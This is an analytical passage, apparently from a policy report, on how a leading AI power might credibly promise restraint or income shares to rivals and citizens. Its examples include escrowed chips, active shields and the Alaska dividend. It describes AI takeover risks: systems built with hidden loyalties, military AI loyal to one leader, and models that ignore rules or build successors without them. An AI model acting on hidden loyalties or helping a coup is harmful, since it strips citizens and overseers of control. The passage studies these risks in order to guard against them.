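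Abundance makes it plausible that a victorious leader would keep its former rival comfortable, but it does much less to make a promise of a one-fifth share believable. Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent. Rich donors gave a little over half a per cent of their national income in the early 1960s and now give about a third of a per cent, although they are several times richer. A leader may also stop paying for reasons other than cost, such as wanting to prevent its rival from ever recovering.

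Even so, the recipient might reasonably accept a share that it could lose. Count everything in yearly payments, and suppose that racing is worth 3 of them, after allowing for its risks. The recipient values next year's payment at 0.9 of this year's. If the payments continue each year with probability s, and their end brings a further loss L, the deal is worth

V = 1 + 0.9[sV − (1 − s)L].

If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the payments stop, and the recipient would lose nothing else, the deal is worth 5.3 and the recipient should take it. It should refuse only if the yearly chance exceeds 26 per cent. But suppose the leader stops paying because it has become dominant, and the recipient also loses its independence, a loss of 5. The deal is then worth only 2.9, and the recipient does slightly better by racing.

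The dilemma is therefore strongest when the recipient would also lose its independence if the payments stopped, and it does not prove that no deal is possible.

### Promising not to use overwhelming power

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could promise not to destroy another state's sovereignty even if AI gave it the power to do so. This is a smaller promise than paying a fifth of AI income forever, so it may be easier to keep.

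They see two main problems. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would deter the United States today might be trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that the country's intentions may change, either because it has a new government or because people may become more aggressive when domination becomes possible.

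The table compares three ways to penalize a government for breaking a promise. An aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rival. The last column shows what happens if AI raises this gain to 1,000 while the penalties stay the same.

| Measure | Cost if it keeps the promise | Cost if it breaks the promise | Net advantage of breaking it | Net advantage if the gain is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
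| Promise alone | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sunk cost of 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Public promise, with reputation worth 40 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 960 |
| Escrow of 120 | 0 | 120 | −20 | 880 |

A public promise restrains a government if breaking it would damage the government's reputation and that penalty would be at least as large as the gain from domination. Patell and Guest doubt that it would be, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states might no longer be able to. They think some deterrent would remain, because a country might prefer prosperity and respect to ruling as a tyrant.

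Sunk costs are expenses that a state cannot recover whatever it does later. In other settings they can reveal sincerity, because only a sincere state will accept them. They do not reveal it here, because an aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a preventive war while it builds up its lead. It would, for example, give up 40 to look peaceful if that let it win 100 later.

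An escrow is a valuable deposit held by a third party, which returns it only if the depositor keeps its word. The depositor might behave until it gets the deposit back and then attack, so Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that the owner can use without withdrawing it. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and operate them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. To prevent that, the United States would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

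The same arrangement could secure a share of income, a use that Patell and Guest do not discuss. The host could switch off a few chips after each missed payment, which is much more believable than going to war. The deposit would have to grow with the American economy to remain a deterrent, and the United States would be trusting a small country with a large part of its computing power.

Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A simpler restriction would disable a missile if it crossed into a rival's airspace. The rival would have to be confident that nobody could remove the restriction, and that the United States had no large stock of unrestricted weapons elsewhere. An active shield also has to recognise attacks correctly, because its owner could fake an attack to unlock it and an enemy could hide a real one to keep it locked. Checking a missile's position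 is easier than deciding who started a war, so Patell and Guest think geographical limits may be easier to agree on.

Automatic degradation works the other way round. If sensors detected an American first strike, a switch might cut off power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. Under the deal, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Russia and China rejected their return, and a rule that governments must carry out is only partly automatic. A physical switch would not depend on governments in this way, but it would carry the greater risk that a false alarm could disable the country's defences.

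The United States could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave. This would be fairly easy and might make the models harder to use for conquest. But it would be a weak guarantee, because developers cannot yet make models follow such rules reliably, and a rival would also need to know that there was no secret model without them. Even a model that followed the rules could make scientific discoveries that people used in weapons, or help build a successor without those rules. Patell and Guest add that a technique for permanently locking in an AI's principles could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

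Ordinary laws have gaps too. Patell and Guest discuss giving Congress more control over decisions to use force. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. An AI-run attack might not meet that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

A modest measure might be enough to reassure real rivals, because they are less than certain that the United States could dominate them and wants to. No single measure would reassure a rival that was certain of both. In the earlier example of preventive attack, China's estimate of the danger rose to 21 per cent, just above its 20 per cent threshold for attacking. That estimate included a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use its advantage to destroy China's independence. If several small measures together lowered that chance to 45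 per cent, the total would fall to 18.9 per cent and China would wait. Such measures seem much better suited to preventing a war in the next few years than to guaranteeing an income for fifty years.

### Citizens with shares and no leverage

Citizens who live on a share of AI wealth could be in the same position as a dependent country. Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and people have used this need to win rights. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave ordinary people the vote to make their promises of redistribution believable. The elites made these promises under threat of revolution and could otherwise have cancelled them once the threat passed, but the vote gave people lasting power to enforce them.

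In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could weaken this bargain. They compare the effect to the resource curse, in which a government that lives on oil income has less reason to invest in its people. If AI did most of the work and provided most of the revenue, governments and companies would have less need for educated, healthy or contented citizens. Drago and Laine recommend building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, spreading it widely and strengthening democratic institutions.

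People seeking power have needed soldiers as well as workers. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group with AI systems might no longer need so many people to cooperate to seize power. They describe three dangers. Leaders could deploy military and government systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve the state. A few people could also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

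Under any of these conditions, a citizen's share certificate would be worth what the new rulers chose to pay. Even without a coup, people can own most of a company's shares without controlling it. Mark Zuckerberg has about 13 per cent of Meta's shares but some 61 per cent of the votes, because his shares carry more votes than other people's. Citizens could similarly own most of the AI industry and have little say over what its systems do.

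The usual reply is that law protects many people who have neither weapons nor work to withhold. Pensioners receive their pensions, and foreign investors win cases in court. A government that confiscated one group's property would frighten other owners. The officials, judges and police who run the system are also used to following its rules. Norway had built strong institutions before it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of a very large oil fund.

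History gives this reply considerable support. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, describes how lenders came to trust the English government after the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament control over its finances. Because people were now willing to lend to it, the government's debt grew from about 1 million pounds in 1688 to almost 17 million nine years later. But North and Weingast think the new rules held partly because Parliament had removed two kings and could plausibly remove another. The lenders did not need their own army, but they did need someone to be able to stop the king from breaking the rules.

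Law can also fail to protect an income that citizens regard as theirs. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut it from about 2,050 dollars to 1,022, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depended on the legislature's yearly budget. Alaskans could still vote, and politicians have fought over the dividend ever since. That is a reasonable outcome for a democracy, but it means residents' votes protect the dividend more than their legal entitlement does.

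Institutions can therefore protect property without arming its owners, as long as the people who enforce the law can refuse unlawful orders. AI threatens this protection when it replaces those people. Davidson and his co-authors propose that military AI should refuse to help with coups, that independent experts should check systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions should have access to the most powerful models, so that no single office controls them. These safeguards would also make American promises abroad more believable. A foreign government worried about who will control American AI in ten years has less to fear if no small group can seize it.
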